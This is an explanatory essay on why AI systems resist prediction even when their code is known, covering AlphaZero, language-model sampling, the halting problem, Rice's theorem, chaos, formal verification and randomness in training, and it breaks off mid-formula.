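# Why AI systems are hard to predict even when their code is known

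## What it means to understand an algorithm and to predict a system

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions for carrying out a computation, and a computer program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can execute. To predict a program is to state something about its behaviour before running it. Anyone who fully understands a short program that has little to compute can predict it, because the machine only follows the instructions. Full understanding of the instructions is not enough to predict game-playing programs, language models and a good deal of ordinary software. The causes differ from case to case: the amount of computation, chance during training or use, skill greater than the predictor's, and mistakes or side effects that the programmers never noticed.

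Some of the puzzlement comes from ambiguous words. A person who claims to know the "code" of an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have read any of several different things, and "predict" covers tasks that range from easy to hopeless.

### The learning algorithm, the weights and the running system

Unlike the programmers of a payroll system, who write the rules that turn hours into wages, the programmers of a neural network don't write rules for its task. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, and the numbers inside it, called *weights*, determine what output it gives for each input. The programmers write the layout of the steps and a *learning algorithm*, which adjusts the weights during training. Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs the network on an example and measures the error of the output with a formula called the loss function. It then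 calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Engineers call this gradient descent. After many of these adjustments, the network may be able to play chess or translate French, even though nobody chose its weights.

The learning algorithm may fill only a few pages, and a person who reads it learns how the weights are produced but not what they are. A person with a copy of the weights has every number but still no explanation of what the numbers do together. To use the weights, another program must feed inputs to the network and turn its outputs into moves or words. People interact with this *running system* and want to predict what it will do.

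AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is a convenient example because its learning algorithm is easy to distinguish from the players it produced. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one learning algorithm, with nearly identical settings, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They trained a separate copy for each game, so the same procedure produced three sets of weights and three different players. Apart from the rules of each game, the procedure contained almost nothing about how to play. Yet during training, the chess copy came to frequently play each of the twelve openings most popular among human players.

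The network inside AlphaZero takes a board position and outputs a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaZero then runs a *tree search*, looking ahead through possible continuations, rather than simply playing the most probable move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that have a high probability under the policy, and that have led to positions with good values. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the result updates the averages used to choose moves in later simulations. When the search stops, the program chooses its move based on how often it tried each candidate.

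For training, AlphaZero plays both sides of the board, which programmers call self-play, and runs 800 simulations before each move. At the end of a game the program has the actual result, *z*, and, for each position, the proportions π in which the search favoured the various moves. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where *v* is the network's value for the position, *p(a)* the probability that it gave to move *a*, θ the whole set of weights and *c* a constant. The squared term shrinks as the network's estimates come closer to real results. The sum over moves pulls the network's probabilities towards the preferences that the search arrived at, and the term in θ discourages very large weights. The next games use the adjusted weights, so a better network guides the search, and the search in turn supplies better targets for the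 network. In chess this went on for 700,000 adjustments and 44 million games, which took nine hours on several thousand specialised chips.

AlphaZero's choice of move depends on how it searches and how it uses the results, as well as on its finished weights. During training, it picked moves at random, with probabilities proportional to how often its search had visited each one. In its test matches, it had a minute to search and always took the most-visited move. Silver and colleagues also found that it played better with more search time.

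A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, divides in the same way, though its outer program can be much simpler. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes all the tokens so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A selection rule then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. For random draws, a setting called temperature controls how often the rule departs from the most probable token. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Each chosen token becomes part of the input to the next round, so one different word near the beginning can lead to a quite different reply.

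A language model's weights come mostly from training on a very large body of text, during which the learning algorithm raises the probability of whichever token came next. Developers then train the weights further, for instance on human ratings of replies. The system a user interacts with also includes the developer's standing instructions, the rule for selecting each token, and often tools such as web search. Someone may know any one of these thoroughly and have no access to the rest.

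### Exact, statistical and outcome prediction

For most systems, whether anyone can predict what they will do depends on the kind of prediction, and there are at least three kinds. *Exact prediction* means naming the particular move, word or action the system will produce. *Statistical prediction* means stating how often it will produce each kind of behaviour. *Outcome prediction* means stating the result it will reach, such as winning, without naming the steps.

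Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the Turing test, described a machine whose answers can be predicted statistically but not exactly. The machine was a differential analyser, which calculated with continuously varying quantities instead of digits, so its answers carried small errors. Turing pointed out that a digital computer could not predict the exact answer the analyser would give when asked for π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a questioner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

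Outcome prediction can succeed where nobody could name the moves. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Anyone who had seen that score could say with fair confidence that AlphaZero would not lose the next game under the same conditions, and could say it without being able to name a single move past the opening. (The confidence does not carry over to other conditions, such as a faster game or a stronger opponent.)

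A person can sometimes predict a chess program's exact move without knowing who will win. Conventional chess programs take their first moves from an opening book, a stored table of positions and replies. Where the table lists only one reply, anyone with a copy can predict the program's move. How precisely a language model's output can be predicted depends on the prompt. Asked for the capital of France, a current model will almost certainly name Paris. If it is asked for a poem about the sea, a reader can predict that the poem will have short lines and probably mention waves, but can't predict the exact words.

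This holds whether or not the system involves chance. A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same complete input. Determinism is a property of the system alone, whereas predictability also depends on what the predictor knows and how much time and equipment they have. Turing set up a small program on the computer at Manchester that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He reported no attempts at this challenge, but his claim that it could not be met is easy to believe because modern ciphers depend on programs of the same kind.

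His challenge does keep the program's text hidden. A patient person who had the text could work out any reply by following the instructions, though that may be running the program by hand rather than predicting it. Randomness doesn't always prevent prediction. A chess program that picks at random from the legal moves is as far from deterministic as a player can be, yet we can predict that it will lose to a grandmaster.

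### One rule, two games

Noughts and crosses (ticktacktoe) and chess make it possible to hold the algorithm fixed and change only the amount of work. The algorithm is a look-ahead rule called minimax. To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some fixed depth. It scores the positions at the bottom with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Then it works back up, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. If V(s, d) is the worth of position *s* when the program looks *d* moves ahead, and *e* is the evaluation function, the whole rule is:

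- V(s, d) = e(s) if d = 0 or the game is over;
- otherwise V(s, d) is the largest value of V(s′, d − 1) if the program is to move, and the smallest if the opponent is, where s′ runs over the positions one move on from *s*.

A student can learn this in an afternoon. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), a history of computing told through chess, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with an early description of it for chess and says that the principles have not fundamentally changed since.

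In noughts and crosses, the first player has nine squares to choose from and the second has eight, so there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 sequences of moves, and fewer in practice because many games end before the board is full. A program that looks nine moves ahead reaches the end of every possible game, so it doesn't need its evaluation function to estimate who is winning. Each square holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a person could print a table of the best move in each. They could then predict the program's exact moves by looking them up, provided they also knew how it chooses between equally good moves. Predicting the outcome is easier still, because neither side can force a win and the program will never lose.

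Chess starts with 20 possible moves and 20 possible replies, and later positions usually allow more. Assuming 30 moves per position, looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. Looking seven ahead means about 22 billion. According to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish examined some 70 million positions a second in their tests, or 4.2 billion in the minute it had for each move. A person checking one position every second, without sleeping, would need about 133 years to do the same. Stockfish searches much further than six or seven moves ahead because it skips many lines that cannot affect its choice or that its rules of thumb mark as unpromising, but a person still could not do the work by hand. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second, but had to run its network to evaluate them.

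Good players can often guess a chess program's move. If it has just lost a queen and can take one back, it will. But when several moves look reasonable, nobody can reliably predict which one the program will play without running its search, or an equivalent one, on a machine. The rule is as easy to understand as it was in noughts and crosses. Because chess is finite, the only obstacle is the amount of computation. Undecidable questions about programs are harder, since no general method can answer them however long it runs.

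### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The belief that a machine's makers must know what it will do is older than the electronic computer. People usually trace it to a remark in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (reprinted in *Ada Lovelace*, 2012). Later writers commonly restate this as the claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, but Turing observed in a footnote that the word "only" is not hers. Lovelace did not mention prediction either, and it was her readers who inferred that we know what a machine will do because we ordered it.

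Turing considered a version of the objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he answered. He said this was because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated carelessly. This is weak evidence about machines, since a more careful person might have been surprised less often, and Turing expected his critics to reply that the surprise did the machine no credit. He made a stronger argument about the source of the error, which he thought was a tendency among philosophers and mathematicians to assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. The assumption is often useful but false, and anyone who forgets this will see no value in merely working out consequences. In the chess example, all the program's moves follow from the rule, but a person can know the rule without knowing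 any of the moves.

Towards the end of the same paper, Turing discussed an apparent paradox about machines that learn. How can a machine's rules change if they already describe how it will react whatever happens to it? He answered that the full rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only more limited, temporary rules. In present terms, learning changes the weights but not the learning algorithm. He concluded, in a remark that fits AlphaZero well, that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it but still able "to some extent" to predict its behaviour.

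Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began work on a checkers (draughts) program in 1949. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, the program searched a tree of positions, scored them with an evaluation function, and adjusted the function's coefficients based on what the search found. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, took IBM's checkers programs as proof that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program was markedly better than the person who had programmed it, and that its tactics might be quite unforeseen. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task.

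Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, except in rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer laid down.

Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel was writing about where a program's behaviour comes from, and he was right about that, since every coefficient in a checkers program of this kind results from a written rule and the games it has processed, as does every weight in AlphaZero. Wiener's concern was what the programmer knows, and when. A programmer who had written the rule for adjusting the coefficients could hardly have listed their values after twenty hours of play without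 going through the same arithmetic. Samuel comes close to granting this with his phrase about subsidiary intentions, because people may not know everything that follows from their own instructions.

Wiener's evidence for his thesis was thin. He gave no record of the games, and a program doesn't have to play well to beat a programmer who is not an expert. According to *Learning to Play*, Samuel's program reached amateur level only around the 1970s. Losing to a program is also different from failing to predict its moves, which can happen even with a program that one beats easily. Wiener himself described a weakness that is evidence against his thesis. The checkers programs played clumsily at the end of a game because they mostly used the same strategy throughout, and it suited a crowded board better than an empty one. Someone who knew the design could have predicted this weakness without being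 able to predict any particular move.

Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. By then the dispute was about danger, which depends not only on the limits of prediction but also largely on whether people notice an unwanted result in time to stop it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have said exactly what the factory would make next, but he did not predict that it would bankrupt him.

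## Why a known program may have to be run to learn what it does

A program can run forever, and watching one for a year doesn't show whether it will stop tomorrow. In 1936, Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone who has read every line of a program may still have no quicker way to learn its result than to run it. Small errors in what they know about the starting conditions may also grow until their forecast is worthless.

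### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually finishes. Solving the *halting problem* would take a procedure that decides, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, repeats the classic proof that there is no such procedure. Suppose that a programmer had written one, D, which always finishes and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs for ever". The programmer could then use D as a part of another program, G:

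- G takes the text of any program P and runs D to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
- If D outputs "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If D outputs "runs for ever", G stops.

When G is run on its own text, it loops if D outputs "halts" for this case and stops if D outputs "runs for ever". D is wrong either way, so nobody can write a D that is always right.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to almost every question about what programs do. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how it is written. Under the theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Examples include "never outputs the number 7" and "gives an answer to every input". Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General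 Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, contrasts these with structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

Pérez-Acle's example shows why questions about a program's behaviour are hard to answer. A gatekeeper must decide, from the code alone, whether a program written by an AI assistant may run, and the only forbidden action is opening a safe. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and then opens the safe. This new program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A gatekeeper who could recognise every safe program could therefore solve the halting problem.

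Both theorems are about a single method that has to be right about every program. Proving things about a particular program is still possible and often easy. For example, a program that prints 7 and stops will not open the safe. But some short programs are very hard to prove things about. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. When he ran the program for up to a million steps, it did not open the safe. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened it at step 1,001.

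If a program ever takes a forbidden action, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no amount of running can show that it never will. Pérez-Acle found that written rules for approving programs can't do better if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval in finite time. Any such rules that approve no unsafe program also fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. He shows how to build one of these safe programs, which searches for evidence of its own safety under the rules and takes the forbidden action if it finds any. Rules that approve no unsafe program can't approve this one, so the search never ends and the program is harmless.

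These are worst cases. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A trial run of eight steps caught all the unsafe programs of length 4 but missed 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. Runs of 128 steps or more missed none. Violations came early when nobody had set out to delay them. But random programs this short are a poor guide to commercial software, and a programmer who wants to hide a violation can delay it for as long as they like.

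### Computational irreducibility

Even when a program is certain to halt, there may be no faster way to learn its result than to run it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this *computational irreducibility* and conjectured that it is common. His examples were elementary cellular automata, which consist of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight possible combinations of three colours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

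Starting from a single black cell, the pattern after *n* steps is at most 2*n* + 1 cells wide, and computing it row by row takes about *n*² updates. Some rules have a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that under rule 158 every even-numbered row has the form 11101110…11101, and that the odd-numbered rows follow a pattern almost as simple. Writing down row one million directly therefore takes a few million operations, while the row-by-row method takes about a trillion.

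Nobody has found a shortcut of this kind for rule 30. Under that rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. The first rows, 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, are easy to check by hand, but the later rows look random over most of their width.

It is tempting to define an irreducible automaton as one whose *n*th row nobody can reach without computing all the earlier rows. Zwirn and Delahaye reject this as too strict. A program might compute slightly altered versions of all the rows and repair only the last one, and it would then avoid the true rows without saving any work. They therefore compare programs with an efficient simulation, meaning the fastest program, up to a constant factor, that produces every row in turn. Let T(n) be the time it needs to reach row *n*.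 An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row *n* for all *n* has to do nearly the same work, in the following sense:

- as it runs, it produces data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order, one item for each row;
- a fixed second program can recover row *i* from rᵢ in F(i) steps, where F(n) becomes negligible beside T(n)/n, the average time that the simulation spends on a row.

From this they prove that no program can compute row *n* of an irreducible automaton more than a constant factor faster than the efficient simulation. Any program that computes row *n* can be modified to pause at each rᵢ and recover the true row. The modified program produces every row, so it is a full simulation. The pauses add almost nothing to the running time, so the original program can't have been significantly faster than the fastest simulation.

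A faster computer will give the answer sooner, because the theorem limits only how the work grows with *n*. The theorem also applies only to programs that work for every *n*; for a single row, someone can always store the answer and print it. The largest gap is that Zwirn and Delahaye had no proven example of irreducibility, and list rule 30, rule 110 and the function that gives the *n*th prime number only as candidates. Irreducibility is hard to prove even for a rule with eight entries, so a claim that some AI system is irreducible is at most a plausible conjecture.

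### Sensitivity to initial conditions

A forecaster can have the right rule, and even a shortcut, and still fail because of a tiny error in the starting value. The standard example is the logistic map, which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another by the formula

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

With r = 4 and a start at 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890 and 0.8219. If *x* is written as sin²(πθ), then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it. The error in *x* also doubles at each step on average, as long as it is small. At that rate, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³, or about 0.86, after 33 steps, and by then the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

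The same substitution gives a formula for any later value, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀), with no need to compute the ones between. What defeats the forecaster is ignorance of the start, and no increase in computing speed will cure that. (Zwirn and Delahaye do list the map as a candidate for irreducibility, for starting values with a limited number of digits, but their definition demands the exact value at every step.)

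Mathematicians call this kind of behaviour chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where neither a person nor any possible AI system could predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces. It makes the same claim about the weather more than ten days ahead, but notes that averages of past weather still support statistical predictions. The logistic map also has predictable statistics. From almost any starting value, *x* is below 0.1 on about 20 per cent of steps, because doubling spreads θ evenly between 0 and 1.

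Chaos is a smaller obstacle to predicting software than to predicting weather. A digital input is exact, so a deterministic program rerun on the same input repeats the same sequence, however chaotic that sequence looks. Chaos still makes prediction hard when part of the input is unknown, such as a robot's next camera image or a user's next message, or when rounding errors differ between two runs of a language model.

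### How far the limits reach real AI systems

The proof that D cannot exist assumes programs with unlimited memory, but real computers have a finite amount. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is deterministic, receives no new input and is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop for ever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore always shows whether it halts. This test is impractical because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary phone has tens of billions of bits.

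Predicting what a program will do within a time limit can also take about as long as running it. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that predict whether a program will open the safe within *T* steps. Against any such checker, a programmer can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough, it is wrong. A checker that always answers correctly must therefore take roughly *T* steps on this program, about as long as running it would take. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it. The one that ran the program for the whole time limit was right at all eight limits he tried, and one that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time. Faster checkers are possible, but on some programs they must give a wrong answer or none.

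A neural network is an easier case. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe that an ordinary network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so a single pass from input to output always halts. Given a test of whether an output is acceptable, someone could determine whether the network always passes by trying all 2ᴸ possible inputs of *L* bits. The question is therefore decidable, but trying every input is impossible in practice. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ pictures.

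AlphaZero's tree search adds a loop around its network, but the search stops after a set number of simulations or a set time. A language model's outer program also has a loop, which ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The model is not guaranteed to produce this token, so developers cap the number of tokens. Many developers now put the model inside an *agent*, a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out actions with tools. Melo and colleagues point out that this further loop removes the guarantee of halting unless it has its own cap. If the agent can also write and run programs, predicting what it will do includes predicting what those programs will do.

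Several recent papers apply Rice's theorem to AI more broadly. Melo and colleagues use it to prove that no algorithm can decide whether all the outputs of an arbitrary AI model will pass a given test. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats "being an artificial general intelligence" as a semantic property and concludes that no computable procedure can certify it soundly and completely, including one that the system runs on itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no general algorithm can tell whether a system that rewrites its own code, even if it is safe now, will still be safe after its next change. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of such limits and note which have proofs. Yampolskiy's argument about systems more intelligent than their predictors relies on the difference in skill between them, not on Rice's theorem.

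Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the more sweeping claim that any truly autonomous system must have undecidable behaviour. His proof relies on the strong assumption that the agent can use its environment as the unlimited memory of a general-purpose computer. Azadi grants in a lemma that the behaviour of less powerful machines is decidable, and an agent with fixed storage and a step limit is such a machine. The proof also shows only that an agent could carry out any computation if given a suitable task, which doesn't imply that its behaviour is undecidable when the task is to book a flight.

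Melo and colleagues take undecidability as a reason to build systems differently. A designer can start from components with proven properties, combine them in ways that preserve those properties, and cap the number of steps so that the system always halts. The designer can also put a filter after the network that applies the test to each output and replaces any failure with a harmless default. The complete system then always passes the test, whatever the weights are, though it runs more slowly and may often give the default. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), is bolder than the argument supports. In the preprint, the researchers acknowledge that a system that halts need not be aligned and that the test is hard to write.

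Gumbau Mezquita replies that a finite, halting design makes the question decidable only for one fixed system at a time, and that the check may still take too long to carry out. He argues that no algorithm can give the guarantee for all finite systems, and that a system that rewrites itself could turn into any of them. His objection is strong against a developer who wants to approve every future version in advance, but much weaker against one who freezes the weights, caps the steps and checks each new version before using it. The second developer's problem is the time each check takes rather than undecidability.

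### Coarse prediction

People rarely need to know every detail of what a system will do. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarser questions might be easier to answer for the 256 elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of a fixed size, gave each block a single value, and looked for another automaton that would predict the block values without using the individual cells. The match had to be exact, so that running the original automaton and then summarising the result gave the same answer as summarising the starting state and then running the coarse automaton.

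They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are also black, so black regions shrink steadily from the edges until they vanish. Someone who follows only the blocks can predict this.

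A coarse description can also be nearly empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step, by marking only the blocks that read 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the prediction is correct but tells us almost nothing else. They call rule 110 irreducible because it can carry out any computation, but Zwirn and Delahaye, who use a stricter definition, leave open whether it is. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a longer paper by Israeli and Goldenfeld, argues that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks grow. But the physicists searched for any summary that worked, whereas a person who depends on a system usually needs to answer a particular question. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which they found no coarse version, and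 they didn't know whether more computing power would have helped.

The prediction that AlphaZero would not lose to Stockfish was also coarse in this sense, but it was based on match results. Nobody derived it from AlphaZero's weights the way Israeli and Goldenfeld derived rule 128 from rule 146.

### Formal verification

Programmers can also choose to write programs they can prove things about. In *formal verification*, people state a property in mathematical terms and prove that a program has it, with a computer checking every step of the proof. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices) with about 8,700 lines of C code. They proved that the C code does what its specification requires for all inputs, which testing could not have shown. The work took about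 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of lower-level code were correct.

A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can execute, and can introduce errors of its own. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original specifies. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested compilers on large numbers of random programs. Every other compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code, but they found no such error in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered.

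Neither project contradicts Rice's theorem, because each team proved something about one program that it had written with the proof in mind. Automatic checkers work despite the theorem by rejecting any program they can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel. The verifier rejects some harmless programs because it can't prove them safe.

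A neural network is harder to verify than a kernel because nobody designed its weights to make a proof easy. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified properties of a set of small networks designed to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Once we know which units are passing their input on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their program ruled out most combinations in large groups instead of checking each one. For most of the networks, they proved that the advice would never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

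Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually to prove a narrower property, that no change smaller than a stated size will alter the label of a given picture. Each proof covers only that picture and others very close to it. For a language model, the property to be proved is hard even to state. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a few inequalities between numbers, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful replies from harmless ones in every conversation.

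## Randomness in training

The proofs that Katz and his colleagues completed for the collision-avoidance networks hold only for the weights they checked. If engineers retrained the networks with the same program and data, they would almost certainly get different weights and would have to repeat the proofs. A learning algorithm normally uses random numbers, so a person who has read it can't say exactly which network it will produce, though they may still be able to say a good deal about what the likely networks have in common.

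Randomness in training limits what people can predict from the code before the weights exist. This uncertainty ends when training does, because a finished network has fixed weights and anyone with access to it can test what it does. The same uncertainty applies to the next network a developer trains with the same code.

### Where the randomness comes from

Programmers start from random weights because if all the units in a layer began with the same weights, they would receive the same adjustments and remain copies of one another. The program also shuffles the training data, and each adjustment uses the next batch of examples in the shuffled order. Both the starting weights and the order come from a formula that turns a single number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same starting weights and the same order.

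Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different weights because of parallel arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In a standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large training run adds up contributions from many processors to calculate each adjustment to the weights, and the order may depend on which processor finishes first. Engineers can fix the order, which usually slows training, and a rerun with the same seed on the same equipment then reproduces every weight. The final weights are still no easier to predict, since nobody knows how to calculate them from the seed without doing the training.

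In self-play, the training data also vary between runs. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) retrained the system to study how it learns. Their program chose the first thirty moves of every training game at random (counting each side's moves separately), favouring the moves that the search had visited most. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities to make the games more varied. Each run therefore learned from different games.

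### How a small difference grows

Gradient descent can enlarge a small difference or erase it, depending on where the difference arises. Suppose that a network has a single weight *w* and that its loss is (w² − 1)²/4. The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. If the program moves the weight by a tenth of the slope each time, every adjustment replaces *w* with

w + 0.1 (w − w³)

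Near zero, w³ is negligible, so each step multiplies *w* by about 1.1. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 reach roughly 0.1 and −0.1 after 48 steps. After 100 steps, one is within 0.01 of 1 and the other within 0.01 of −1. Runs that start at 0.5 and 0.6 both converge to 1. Once they are close to 1, each step shrinks the gap between them by about a fifth.

A rounding error can have the same effect as a different starting weight. If an error in the sixteenth decimal place grows by 10 per cent a step, it reaches a size of 1 in fewer than 400 steps, and training a language model takes many thousands. Most errors don't occur at a point where a tiny difference changes the direction of training, but a real network has millions or billions of weights, so two runs can diverge in many places.

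Many of these divergences between runs do not affect behaviour. In the example, both runs reach a loss of zero with opposite weights. In a real network, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Comparing the weights of two runs therefore reveals little about whether they behave differently, so researchers usually compare outputs or scores.

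In self-play, a network's early quirks affect its later training data, whereas a language model's quirks don't change the fixed collection of text it trains on. In the runs by McGrath and colleagues, the network trained on positions drawn from the latest million that self-play had produced, and every 1,000 steps the program began using the newest network to generate games. An early network may, by chance, give slightly more probability to one of two good replies. The search then visits that reply more often, training raises its probability further, and the next games contain still more examples of it. The network also gets more practice in the positions that follow it. If the neglected reply is stronger, the noise added to the search can lead the search to try it more, and the results of the games then push the network back towards it. If the two replies are equally good, the results don't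 correct the preference.

Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows how much such feedback can amplify an early chance event. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls always settles eventually, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first few draws have most of the influence. Even someone who fully knows the rule cannot predict the final proportion before the draws begin. Unlike the urn, AlphaZero gets better results from good moves, so the comparison fits only choices between moves of about equal worth.

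### What repeated runs have in common

The direct way to measure the effects of randomness in training is to train the same network many times. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* with Pythia, a family of small language models with public training data, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They trained nine new models at each size, adding 45 runs to the existing five. Each new run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

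The runs were mostly consistent. On multiple-choice tests, networks of the same size reached similar accuracy whatever their seed, and they improved at similar stages of training. The researchers counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the largest networks. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold was only a rule of thumb, since a formal statistical test would have required more tasks. However, the same two runs were also the only ones whose error rose in sudden spikes during training.

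Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

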